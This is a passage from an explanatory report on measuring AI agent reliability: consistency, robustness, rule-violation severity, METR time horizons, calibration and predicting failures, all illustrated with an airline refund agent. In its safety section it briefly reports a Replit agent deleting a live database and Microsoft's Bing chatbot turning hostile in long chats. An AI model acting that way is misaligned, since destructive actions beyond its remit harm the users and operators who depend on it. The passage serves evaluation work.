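where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL(*P*‖*M*) is the sum of *P* × log₂(*P*/*M*) over the kinds of action. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies match and 1 if the runs have no action in common. Suppose one run consists half of booking lookups and half of policy checks, and another consists only of lookups. Their divergence is 0.31. The consistency score is one minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs, so these two runs would score 0.69.

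The second score compares the order of the actions. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and again subtracts the average from one. If the refund agent reads the message, looks up the booking, checks the policy and pays in one run, but checks the policy before looking up the booking in the next, the frequencies are identical and the first score is 1.0. Matching the order takes two replacements among four actions, so the second score is 0.5. Princeton's *Methodology* adds that both comparisons use only successful runs, since failed ones may differ for unrelated reasons.

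The agents on the tracker tended to choose the same tools each time but use them in a different order. Every agent scored higher for consistency in the kinds of action it took (0.77 to 0.90) than in their order (0.58 to 0.78). The score counts a harmless change in order, such as swapping two lookups during a refund, the same as a serious one, such as sometimes paying the refund before checking the policy.

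Costs vary too. For each resource, such as money, time or number of calls, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation (CV). They average this over the resources and convert it to a score:

*C*(resource) = exp(−average CV).

If five attempts at one refund cost 10, 12, 8, 11 and 9 cents, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.14 and the resource consistency score is 0.87. The agents scored between 0.68 and 0.81, which correspond to typical spreads of 39% and 21% around the mean. Resource use varied more on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because an agent that browses the open web can take more varied paths. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources.

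Not everyone wants a consistent agent. A brainstorming tool is of little use if it produces the same ideas every time, and an agent that can try another method may get past a problem that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this objection and reply that users can leave out or reweight any measure that conflicts with their purpose. That is reasonable advice for a company choosing an agent, but it weakens the case for a single overall score, because two companies that follow it will rank the same agents differently. The objection also applies less to consistency of outcomes than to consistency of actions, since people may want varied ideas or methods but are unlikely to want a tool that works only some of the time.

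### Changed wording, faults and formats

Robustness is the share of ordinary accuracy that survives a change in conditions:

*R* = min(accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under ordinary conditions, 1).

An agent whose score falls from 60% to 51% when customers write less formally has a robustness of 0.85, the ratio of the second score to the first. The study computes this ratio separately for rewordings, faults and changes of format, then averages the three.

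The ratio compares totals, as the trust scores did. If rewording makes an agent fail five requests it used to get right and succeed on five it used to get wrong, it still scores 1.0, although ten customers received a different outcome. Because the ratio is capped at 1, it also counts random losses but not random gains. This can matter on τ-bench, where one task out of 26 is worth almost four percentage points.

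GPT-4o produced the rewordings by imitating how people type, with abbreviations, typing errors and half-finished sentences. It was instructed to keep all the information in the original. The agents differed most on this test, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Most recent models lost little on τ-bench, but several dropped markedly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think the tasks explain the difference. Only a few sequences of actions can change a flight, however the customer phrases the request, while a question that requires searching the web leaves far more room for a small misreading to grow.

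Some of the differences may arise because the rewordings changed the tasks. One published example begins with a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names France and Paris, which removes two steps from the problem. If other rewordings also made tasks easier or left something out, the ratio measures more than sensitivity to style.

The agents did much better with faults, such as timeouts, server errors and truncated data. Eight of the 15 scored 1.00, and the lowest scored 0.81. But the test was gentler than its stated fault probability of 0.2 suggests. According to the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent meets the fault. The agent meets a fault on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so in a task with ten calls it would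 have about an 81% chance of meeting none. The high scores are good evidence that agents cope with an occasional timeout, but not that they would cope with a booking system that keeps going down.

Format changes caused little trouble either, with scores from 0.82 to 1.00. Typical changes turned "14:00" into "2:00 PM" or renamed a field from "flight_number" to "flightNumber". The researchers point out that these are a small part of the changes that happen in real systems, where a supplier may reorganise a whole database.

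### Frequency and severity of violations

An agent can complete a task and still break a rule on the way, for instance by opening an account before it has verified the caller's identity. The study's safety measures cover such violations. Compliance is the share of tasks without any violation. For the tasks that do have one, the worst violation gets a weight of 0.25 if it is low in severity, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. The safety score is one minus the product of frequency and average severity:

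safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those violations).

Suppose one refund agent commits a grave violation on 1% of requests, such as cancelling a stranded passenger's onward ticket. Its score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Another agent commits minor violations on 4% of requests, such as small errors in the amount it pays, and its score is also 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. Over 10,000 requests, the first agent would seriously harm 100 people and the second would inconvenience 400, a difference that would matter to most airlines.

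Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare disasters. But the safety score is itself an average, so it has the same problem. It is more informative to read its two parts separately: how often an agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are. On the Princeton tracker, for example, two agents both have a safety score of 0.98, but one broke a rule in about 3% of tasks with an average severity weight of 0.56, and the other in about 4% with an average weight of 0.29.

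The study's weights are also a matter of choice, and they are mild. The researchers had GPT-4o grade each problem from 0 to 10 and told it to grade exposure of personal data from 6 to 8, a range they called "high". But they then counted grades above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5. Only grades above 8, such as those for lost data and destructive operations, get the full weight. As a result, leaking one customer's details counts the same as two minor mistakes in other tasks.

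Compliance ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 across the 15 agents, and the newest models broke far fewer rules than the oldest. The most common violations on τ-bench were charging or refunding the wrong amount. High-severity violations were rare, but a test of this size could easily miss them. Even if the 130 runs (five for each of 26 tasks) were independent, a violation that occurs once in a hundred runs would have about a 27% chance of never appearing.

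This limits the researchers' claim that their measures could have given early warning of failures such as the Replit agent's deletion of a live database. They did not test the Replit agent, and a tester would have needed either many runs or a scenario that happened to lead the agent to delete something. Since GPT-4o's judgements may also contain mistakes, an airline would do well to have staff read the most serious cases.

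### Errors over a hundred steps

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. The reliability formula applies to steps as well as requests. If a task needs 100 steps, each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, and any mistake makes the task fail, the chance of success is again about 37%. To finish 90% of such tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

This calculation depends on all three of its assumptions, and agents often violate them. People still often use it to argue that agents cannot do long jobs.

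Recovering from errors changes the result most. A coding agent that runs its code, sees an error message and fixes the cause has made a mistake but has not failed the task. If an agent catches and repairs half of its errors, the chance of success in the example rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine out of ten, the chance is 90%. The steps that matter are then those the agent cannot undo, such as sending a payment, and those where an error leaves no sign.

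Shared causes also make the calculation too pessimistic. If one booking in a hundred has a corrupted record that spoils every step the agent takes on it, and the agent makes no other mistakes, then the agent gets 99% of its steps right on average, as before, but it also completes 99% of its tasks. Because the errors are concentrated in a few bookings, they lower the overall success rate less, and the airline has some chance of finding what those bookings have in common.

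In other situations the calculation is too optimistic. The 99% may come from tests of single steps that start from a clean state, while in real use the agent works with its own notes and files, which may contain earlier mistakes. If its error rate rose evenly from 1% at the first step to 3% at the last, the chance of success would fall to about 13%. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 became hostile or invented facts during long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting their length. Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent for only five minutes at a time on τ-bench and ten on GAIA, and they list reliability over hours or days as a question for later research.

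No single formula converts the success rate of a step into that of a long task, so testing long tasks directly is safer.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It gives agents software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

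METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve behind the figures. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β sets how steeply success declines. Turning this around gives the horizon for any success rate:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), so a shallow curve puts it far below the 50% horizon. In METR's analysis of March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore reduces the length of task it can be given to less than a tenth.

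If failures occurred at a constant rate per minute of human work, as in the calculation with 100 steps, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or nearly four hours. The actual gap is much larger, partly because occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve. When METR's analyst replaced the model's results with perfect ones on all tasks under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled. But the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell to 9 hours despite the better results, because the new curve was steeper.

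An airline would be more interested in a 99% horizon, which METR does not report. METR says that measuring one would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. Extended to 99%, the curve for Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of roughly 20 seconds, while a constant rate of failure with the same 50% horizon gives about 10 minutes, so the present data would do little to settle the figure. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the two it does report, because those two have followed similar trends, but a growth rate does not give the current length of the 99% horizon.

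A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether an agent gets consistent results when it repeats a task. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. Much of the apparent chance in the curve is therefore a difference between tasks, and a user who could tell the three groups apart would get far more from the agent than the 50% figure suggests.

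By May 2026 the newest models were becoming too capable for these tasks to measure well, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and concluded that the models' capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, and that the update, which added much longer tasks, found some capabilities still growing exponentially. The update also included work that needs judgement, and the models were weaker at this than at coding. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at grading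 philosophical arguments.

Independent analysis found the growth rate of these time horizons more reliable than their absolute lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. However, if the human completion times were systematically wrong by as much as they differ between people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are least certain for the longest tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that, in the task set METR adopted in January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

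Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

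Another criticism is that the test tasks differ from real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam had to infer the METR horizons from a general index of capability, and the companies' tasks and grading differ from METR's. But the direction of the gap is consistent with METR's warning that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that agents do worse on messier ones. A horizon describes performance on one collection of tasks, so the airline would need one measured on its own tasks.

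### Whether greater accuracy makes the other measures redundant

Although horizons are growing fast, Rabanser and colleagues report that reliability has lagged behind. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results). Over the study period, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The pattern held when the researchers added the newest models after a first round that ended in January 2026. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

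Accuracy on the tracker runs from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, partly because reliability had less room to rise. Several agents had already reached the maximum scores for faults and formats. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.20 for outcome consistency over five runs, whereas an agent that gets nothing right scores zero for accuracy. The ranges therefore don't show that accuracy is improving several times as fast as reliability. The two are also related, since the four most accurate agents have the four highest reliability scores. The result for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is harder to explain by differences in scale, because accuracy rose and the reliability score did not. That result comes from one benchmark and one set of supporting software for the agents, and the authors acknowledge that other software could produce different results.

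Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that separate measures of reliability are only a temporary need, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They reply that this is true only in the limit of perfect accuracy. They compare it with fairness, where a perfectly accurate classifier would treat every group equally well, but no such classifier exists. Agents remain far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

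Sceptics have a strong case that measuring outcome consistency separately adds little once accuracy is high, even if it is short of 100%. At 99% accuracy, two attempts at the same request can have different outcomes at most 2% of the time, whatever the pattern of failures.

High accuracy does not guarantee that an agent is robust or that its failures are minor. An agent can be right on every test request and still fail when customers write in another style, because its accuracy was measured only under the test's conditions. The failures of an agent with 99% accuracy may also be all trivial or all disastrous. Accuracy would make separate robustness and safety tests redundant only if it were measured across every condition the agent will meet, with every broken rule counted as a failure. Measuring accuracy that way would already include those tests.

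Models released since the study have not reached the limit either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard it expects of an employee. The trial measured quality rather than consistency, but it supports the reply that on open-ended work the strongest models still fail often enough that how they fail matters.

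## Predictability: knowing which actions are likely to fail

To decide which of an agent's refunds to check, staff need a confidence figure for each request, and the figure must be lower for the requests that go wrong. Rabanser and colleagues treat this as predictability and measure it in three ways, which can give very different results for the same agent.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

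Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an agent attaches 80% confidence to a hundred refunds, about 80 of them should turn out right. To measure this, testers sort the tasks into bins by confidence (Princeton uses ten bins of equal width). They find the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, then average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (tasks in bin / all tasks) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|.

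Discrimination is the tendency to give higher confidence to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. Testers pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, counting a tie as half. This share equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). An agent that ranks every success above every failure scores 1.0, and guessing scores 0.5.

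The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)².

Lower is better, and the score responds to both calibration and discrimination.

Rabanser and colleagues describe two agents for which these measures diverge. Suppose each attempts ten tasks and succeeds on seven. Agent A reports 70% confidence on every task. Agent B reports 95% on the seven successes and 30% on the three failures.

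| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.125 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.029 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help anyone decide which three tasks to check. A person using Agent B, which is less well calibrated, will catch all three failures by checking every task rated below 50%.

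Poor calibration is also easier to repair. With enough past outcomes, the airline could learn to read Agent B's 95% as nearly 100% and its 30% as nearly zero. Converting Agent A's figure would not help, because it is the same for every task.

The treatment of ties matters because some agents repeatedly report the same round number. The formula printed in Rabanser and colleagues' paper gives no credit for ties, which would put Agent A at 0, while Princeton's *Methodology* gives half credit.

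### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Suppose an agent's true chance of success is *p* and it reports *c*. Its expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. If the true chance is 70%, the expected error is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 90% and 0.30 for a report of 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if, as here, only the honest probability gets the best expected score.

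Some other reasonable-looking scoring rules don't reward honest confidence. If testers scored the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of the squared difference, an agent with a 70% chance of success would have an expected error of 0.42 if it reported 70%, but only 0.30 if it reported 100%. Calibration error does not penalize an agent for withholding what it knows. An agent that could tell its good refunds from its bad ones could still get a perfect score by reporting its average success rate every time.

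The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), makes Brier scores misleading when comparing agents of different accuracy. Like Agent A, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time and always reports 95% cannot pick out its failures, but its Brier score is 0.048 instead of 0.21. Princeton's predictability score is one minus the Brier score, so it would be 0.95 instead of 0.79. A fairer test is whether an agent's forecasts score better than a constant forecast of its own success rate.

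### Acting only above a threshold

In selective action, the system acts when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise defers, for example by passing the request to staff. Coverage is the share of tasks it acts on, and risk is the share of those tasks on which it fails. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered gives a risk-coverage curve.

Agent B's risk stays at zero up to 70% coverage, then rises to 12.5% at 80%, 22% at 90% and 30% at 100%. Agent A can only act on everything or nothing. If it broke the ties at random, its risk would average 30% at every level of coverage. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm an error does compared with the effort a check takes.

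The erratic refund agent resembles Agent A, because an honest forecast made from the request alone is always 60%. The steady agent could resemble Agent B if a method can recognise agency tickets. To predict the erratic agent's failures, a method would have to examine the attempt itself, for instance by detecting that the agent misread the policy this time.

### Conformal prediction

A threshold that worked on past requests may not work on the next ones. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee, though a narrower one than people often assume. In its simplest version, split conformal prediction, the system returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose the refund agent assigns a probability to each of four outcomes: full refund, partial refund, voucher and refusal. The procedure is as follows:

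1. The airline sets aside 99 past requests with known correct outcomes, none of which anyone used to build or adjust the agent.
2. It gives each request a score for how badly the agent's probabilities fit the correct outcome. A simple score is one minus the probability that the agent gave to that outcome.
3. It chooses how often it will tolerate missing the correct outcome, say 10%, and sorts the 99 scores. The cutoff is the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.80.
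4. For a new request, it keeps every outcome whose score would be 0.80 or less, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 20%.

If the agent assigns 70% to a full refund, 22% to a partial one and 8% to the rest for a new request, the set contains two outcomes and the request goes to staff. If it assigns 93% to a full refund, the set contains only that outcome and the agent can act.

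The set will contain the correct outcome with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee requires the 99 old requests and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new request's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If the agent's probabilities are inaccurate, the sets are larger and staff have more work, but the guarantee still holds. It no longer holds if the mix of requests changes. When the tour operator collapses and many agency tickets arrive, the new requests no longer resemble the old ones, and nearly all their scores may be above the cutoff.

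Even with exchangeable data, the 90% is an average, and *From Debate to Decision* (2026) notes that it does not hold for every case or subgroup. In a quiet week when 10% of tickets are agency tickets, the guarantee would still hold if the sets contained the correct outcome for every ordinary ticket but for no agency ticket. The 90% also averages over the choice of past requests, so with one particular group of 99, the true long-run rate could easily be anywhere from about 83% to 95%.

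The guarantee also does not limit the error rate among the refunds that the agent handles alone. Suppose 600 of 1,000 requests produce a set with a single outcome. All 100 misses that the guarantee permits could fall among those 600, for an error rate of 17%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore targets the error rate among only the answers that the system gives.

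Failures are harder to predict when an agent takes many steps. Each action changes the situation the agent faces next, so later steps may not resemble those in the calibration data, and errors at different steps depend on one another. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that improving calibration at each step does not ensure calibration for the whole task. Treating a complete request as one case avoids part of the problem, but the airline would still need a list of possible outcomes, which is easy to write for refunds and much harder for a coding job.

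### Confidence before, during and after a task

The simplest source of confidence is the agent's own report. In the Princeton study, each agent rated its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration was poor in many of the older models but noticeably better in recent ones, and Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

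Some of the gain in calibration may come from higher accuracy alone. An agent that always reports 85% confidence has a calibration error of 0.45 when it succeeds on 40% of tasks and 0.05 when it succeeds on 80%. Faulty answer keys can also distort the measure, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues restricted τ-bench to the tasks with verified answers, predictability improved more than any other aspect of reliability.

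*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of success based on information from different stages of a task. Three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. A fresh copy of the same model estimated the chance of success from what was known before the work began, partway through, or after it was complete. In a further version, the copy had to search the finished code for bugs before giving its estimate. The copies could read files but not run tests. Each cell below gives the average estimate, followed by discrimination.

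| When the model estimated | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%; 0.62 | 99%; 0.53 | 64%; 0.64 |
| Three-quarters through | 47%; 0.53 | 67%; 0.64 | 17%; 0.52 |
| After the work | 73%; 0.58 | 77%; 0.51 | 61%; 0.55 |
| After a search for bugs | 61%; 0.55 | 62%; 0.57 | 47%; 0.64 |
| *Actual success rate* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |

For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews made afterwards, even though the early estimates used less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. On one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model initially estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. After seeing the code, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the code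 failed.

The differences are too small to show which moment is best. Because so few tasks succeeded, the 95% ranges for Claude's estimates are wide, at 0.49 to 0.78 for the early ones and 0.42 to 0.67 for the later ones. Gemini's estimates were best partway through. Kaddour and colleagues also found that confidence usually fell as GPT and Claude worked, but by about the same amount whether the task succeeded or failed. Claude's fell slightly further on the successes.

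None of the models beat a constant forecast. Predicting GPT's 35% success rate every time would have given a Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.31 for the best of GPT's own estimates from before or after the work. The corresponding scores are 0.17 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.20 and 0.26 for Claude.

Searching for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model, but it cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. It lowered GPT's estimates by almost the same amount on successes and failures, so it did little to help distinguish them. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates to fit the outcomes cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the search for bugs. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on the failures, which would make failures easier to identify, but with 100 tasks that difference could be chance.

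Newer models have since come out and may judge their own work better, but the Princeton results for GAIA are a reason not to assume that they do.

### Agreement between runs

An airline could also run the agent several times on each request and use the share of runs that agree as a confidence score. This would quickly expose the erratic agent, but it would mislead the airline about the steady agent, which would repeat the same wrong answer on agency tickets and so receive full confidence. Agreement is probably better evidence when there are many ways to go wrong, because five independent attempts at a calculation are unlikely to produce the same wrong number.

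Consulting different models does not necessarily help predict failure. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, all three models made the same forecast of success or failure on 87% of tasks before the work began, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. After a search for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared forecasts were correct.

### Internal signals and trained predictors

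A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. These probabilities require no extra computation, but they mainly reflect how likely the wording is, so a message with high probabilities can still confirm the wrong refund.

A separate model can be trained to predict whether an agent will succeed at a task. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) reduced the record of each task to 48 features, such as how token probabilities changed from one step to the next and how many steps the agent took, and used them to fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The regression generally predicted success better than neural networks did when only 100 to 400 records were available, which is encouraging for an airline that has to pay people to grade each case.

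Calibration improved much more than discrimination. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the agents' own reports had a calibration error of 0.656, and the best version of the trained predictor cut it to 0.031. Discrimination rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. The predictor had apparently learned that success was rare but little about when it would occur. Discrimination improved more on two other benchmarks, rising from 0.66 to 0.75 on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, and from 0.59 to 0.71 on GPQA, which tests scientific reasoning.

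In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recorded models' activations at the end of every action. Activations are the numbers a model computes to produce each token. One of their methods averages the activations over the task, compresses the average to 64 numbers and uses those 64 numbers to predict success. They tested three small open models on command-line, database and Python tasks, which gave nine combinations.

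Rescaled token probabilities did worst, with discrimination between 0.45 and 0.70. Zhang and colleagues' method scored 0.58 to 0.80, and the activation method 0.65 to 0.84. In every combination, either the activation method or a related one that tracks changes in the activations had the best discrimination and Brier score.

One of the results is a real example of Agent A. For DeepSeek-Coder on Python tasks, the rescaled token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.002, the lowest in the comparison. But their discrimination was 0.52, and their Brier score of 0.230 was about what a constant forecast would have achieved. A supplier could truthfully advertise the calibration error alone, even though the probabilities are of almost no use for predicting failures.

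Mammen and colleagues trained and tested the activation method on the same kinds of task, so its performance on unfamiliar work is uncertain. An airline that rents a closed model over the internet usually cannot see the model's activations. An airline with access to them could in principle score a refund just before paying it, because the method leaves out the final step, in which the agent submits its work.

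### Training an agent to forecast its own success

Developers can also train the agent itself to predict its success more accurately, instead of adding a second model. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on household tasks in the text-based game ALFWorld. At each step, the agent chose an action and reported the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. Training rewarded success and a low squared error in the forecast, with further terms to stop the probabilities from bunching together.

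Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this drop came from the agent learning to report lower confidence on average, since it had been reporting about 48% and succeeded on only 20% of attempts. But discrimination over the first three steps also rose, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent still solved about as many tasks as before.

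Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. That is about three times the average, but at least a third of these steps still came from failed attempts. The very highest confidence scores were no more trustworthy than those slightly below them.

Hathidara focused on early steps because a score for all steps can mislead. Successful attempts in this game were short, so most late steps belonged to attempts that would fail. Over all steps, a rule that lowered confidence at every step, regardless of what the agent did, distinguished successful attempts from failing ones better than the trained agent did. Over the first three steps, the rule was no better than chance.

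The experiment also separated two abilities that a single discrimination score combines. An agent may recognise which tasks it tends to fail, or that a particular attempt is going badly. The first ability would help with the steady refund agent and the second with the erratic one. In ALFWorld, nearly all the improvement was in recognising tasks. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training had not detectably improved how well they could be told apart. In a second game, TextWorld, training did improve this during the first few steps, so the ability may be learnable.

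The theoretical advantage of a proper scoring rule was not evident in discrimination. On recorded shopping tasks, six reward formulas, including the improper rule that uses the plain difference, gave AUROC values between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping error ranges. This is consistent with the theory, because exaggerated forecasts can still be in the right order. Users who need the percentages themselves to be accurate have more reason to insist on a proper rule.

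### Predicting success from the demands of a task

Some predictors need only a description of the task and a record of how the system did on other tasks. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven of the scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual a question is. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those of a human panel.

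A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 has abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model gets 90.5% of the set right. OlymMATH problems demand 4 or 5 on some scales, and the model gets 13.3% right. Its average score across both sets would be a poor predictor of its score on either one.

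To predict success on individual questions, the researchers trained a statistical model on the ratings, together with a measure of how easy each answer was to guess. They compared it with one predictor based on numerical summaries of the words in the question and another made by training a language model on the questions directly. The 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues gives the average discrimination for 15 language models:

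| Questions to predict | Rated demands | Summaries of the wording | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings have little advantage over the predictor based on wording on familiar benchmarks, but they predict much better on new ones, where the wording predictor does no better than guessing. Their calibration error also stays low, at 0.04 even on new benchmarks. Using a model's average accuracy as the forecast gives a discrimination of 0.5 in every row, because the forecast is the same for every question.

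Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a short account of the same research, reports that the method is about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. This figure may be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which is 0.88 in the preprint. If so, it measures how often the method rated a task the model completed as more likely to succeed than one it failed, not how often the method's forecasts were correct.

The models in this study answered questions and did not carry out long tasks with tools. An agent's success may depend on whether a booking system is available or what a customer says next, which no rating of the initial request can capture. Predictions also worsened most for the strongest models on new benchmarks. The score for predictions about OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to having too few questions hard enough to show where such models fail.

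### Estimates for each situation

When a system does one job in varied surroundings, the surroundings may predict failure better than the job does. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide a system's operating conditions into situations and keep a separate subjective opinion for each one. They tested the method on a detector of people and vehicles in driving images.

Across all conditions, the detector found an estimated 65.3% of the people in the images. The estimate was 65.0% in clear daylight, 58.1% on rainy nights, and only 25.0% in fog at dawn or dusk. The fog estimate is based on just 22 people, of whom the detector found five. Its uncertainty is 0.083, compared with 0.0001 for the pooled estimate, and under the usual assumptions the true rate could be from about 10% to 45%. That range may be too narrow, because the method counts each person as independent evidence although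 several may appear in one image. A car that relied on the pooled estimate would greatly overestimate its ability to detect people in fog.

Separate estimates by ticket type would also distinguish the two refund agents, whose pooled scores are identical. The steady agent would score 98% on ordinary tickets and 2% on agency tickets, while the erratic agent would score near 60% on both.

Someone has to choose the right features first, and each added feature leaves less data for each situation. Three yes-or-no features create eight situations, and ten create 1,024, most of which would have little or no data. The driving data contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The resulting estimate of 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67, comes mostly from the starting assumption. Engineers can use it mainly to decide where to test next.

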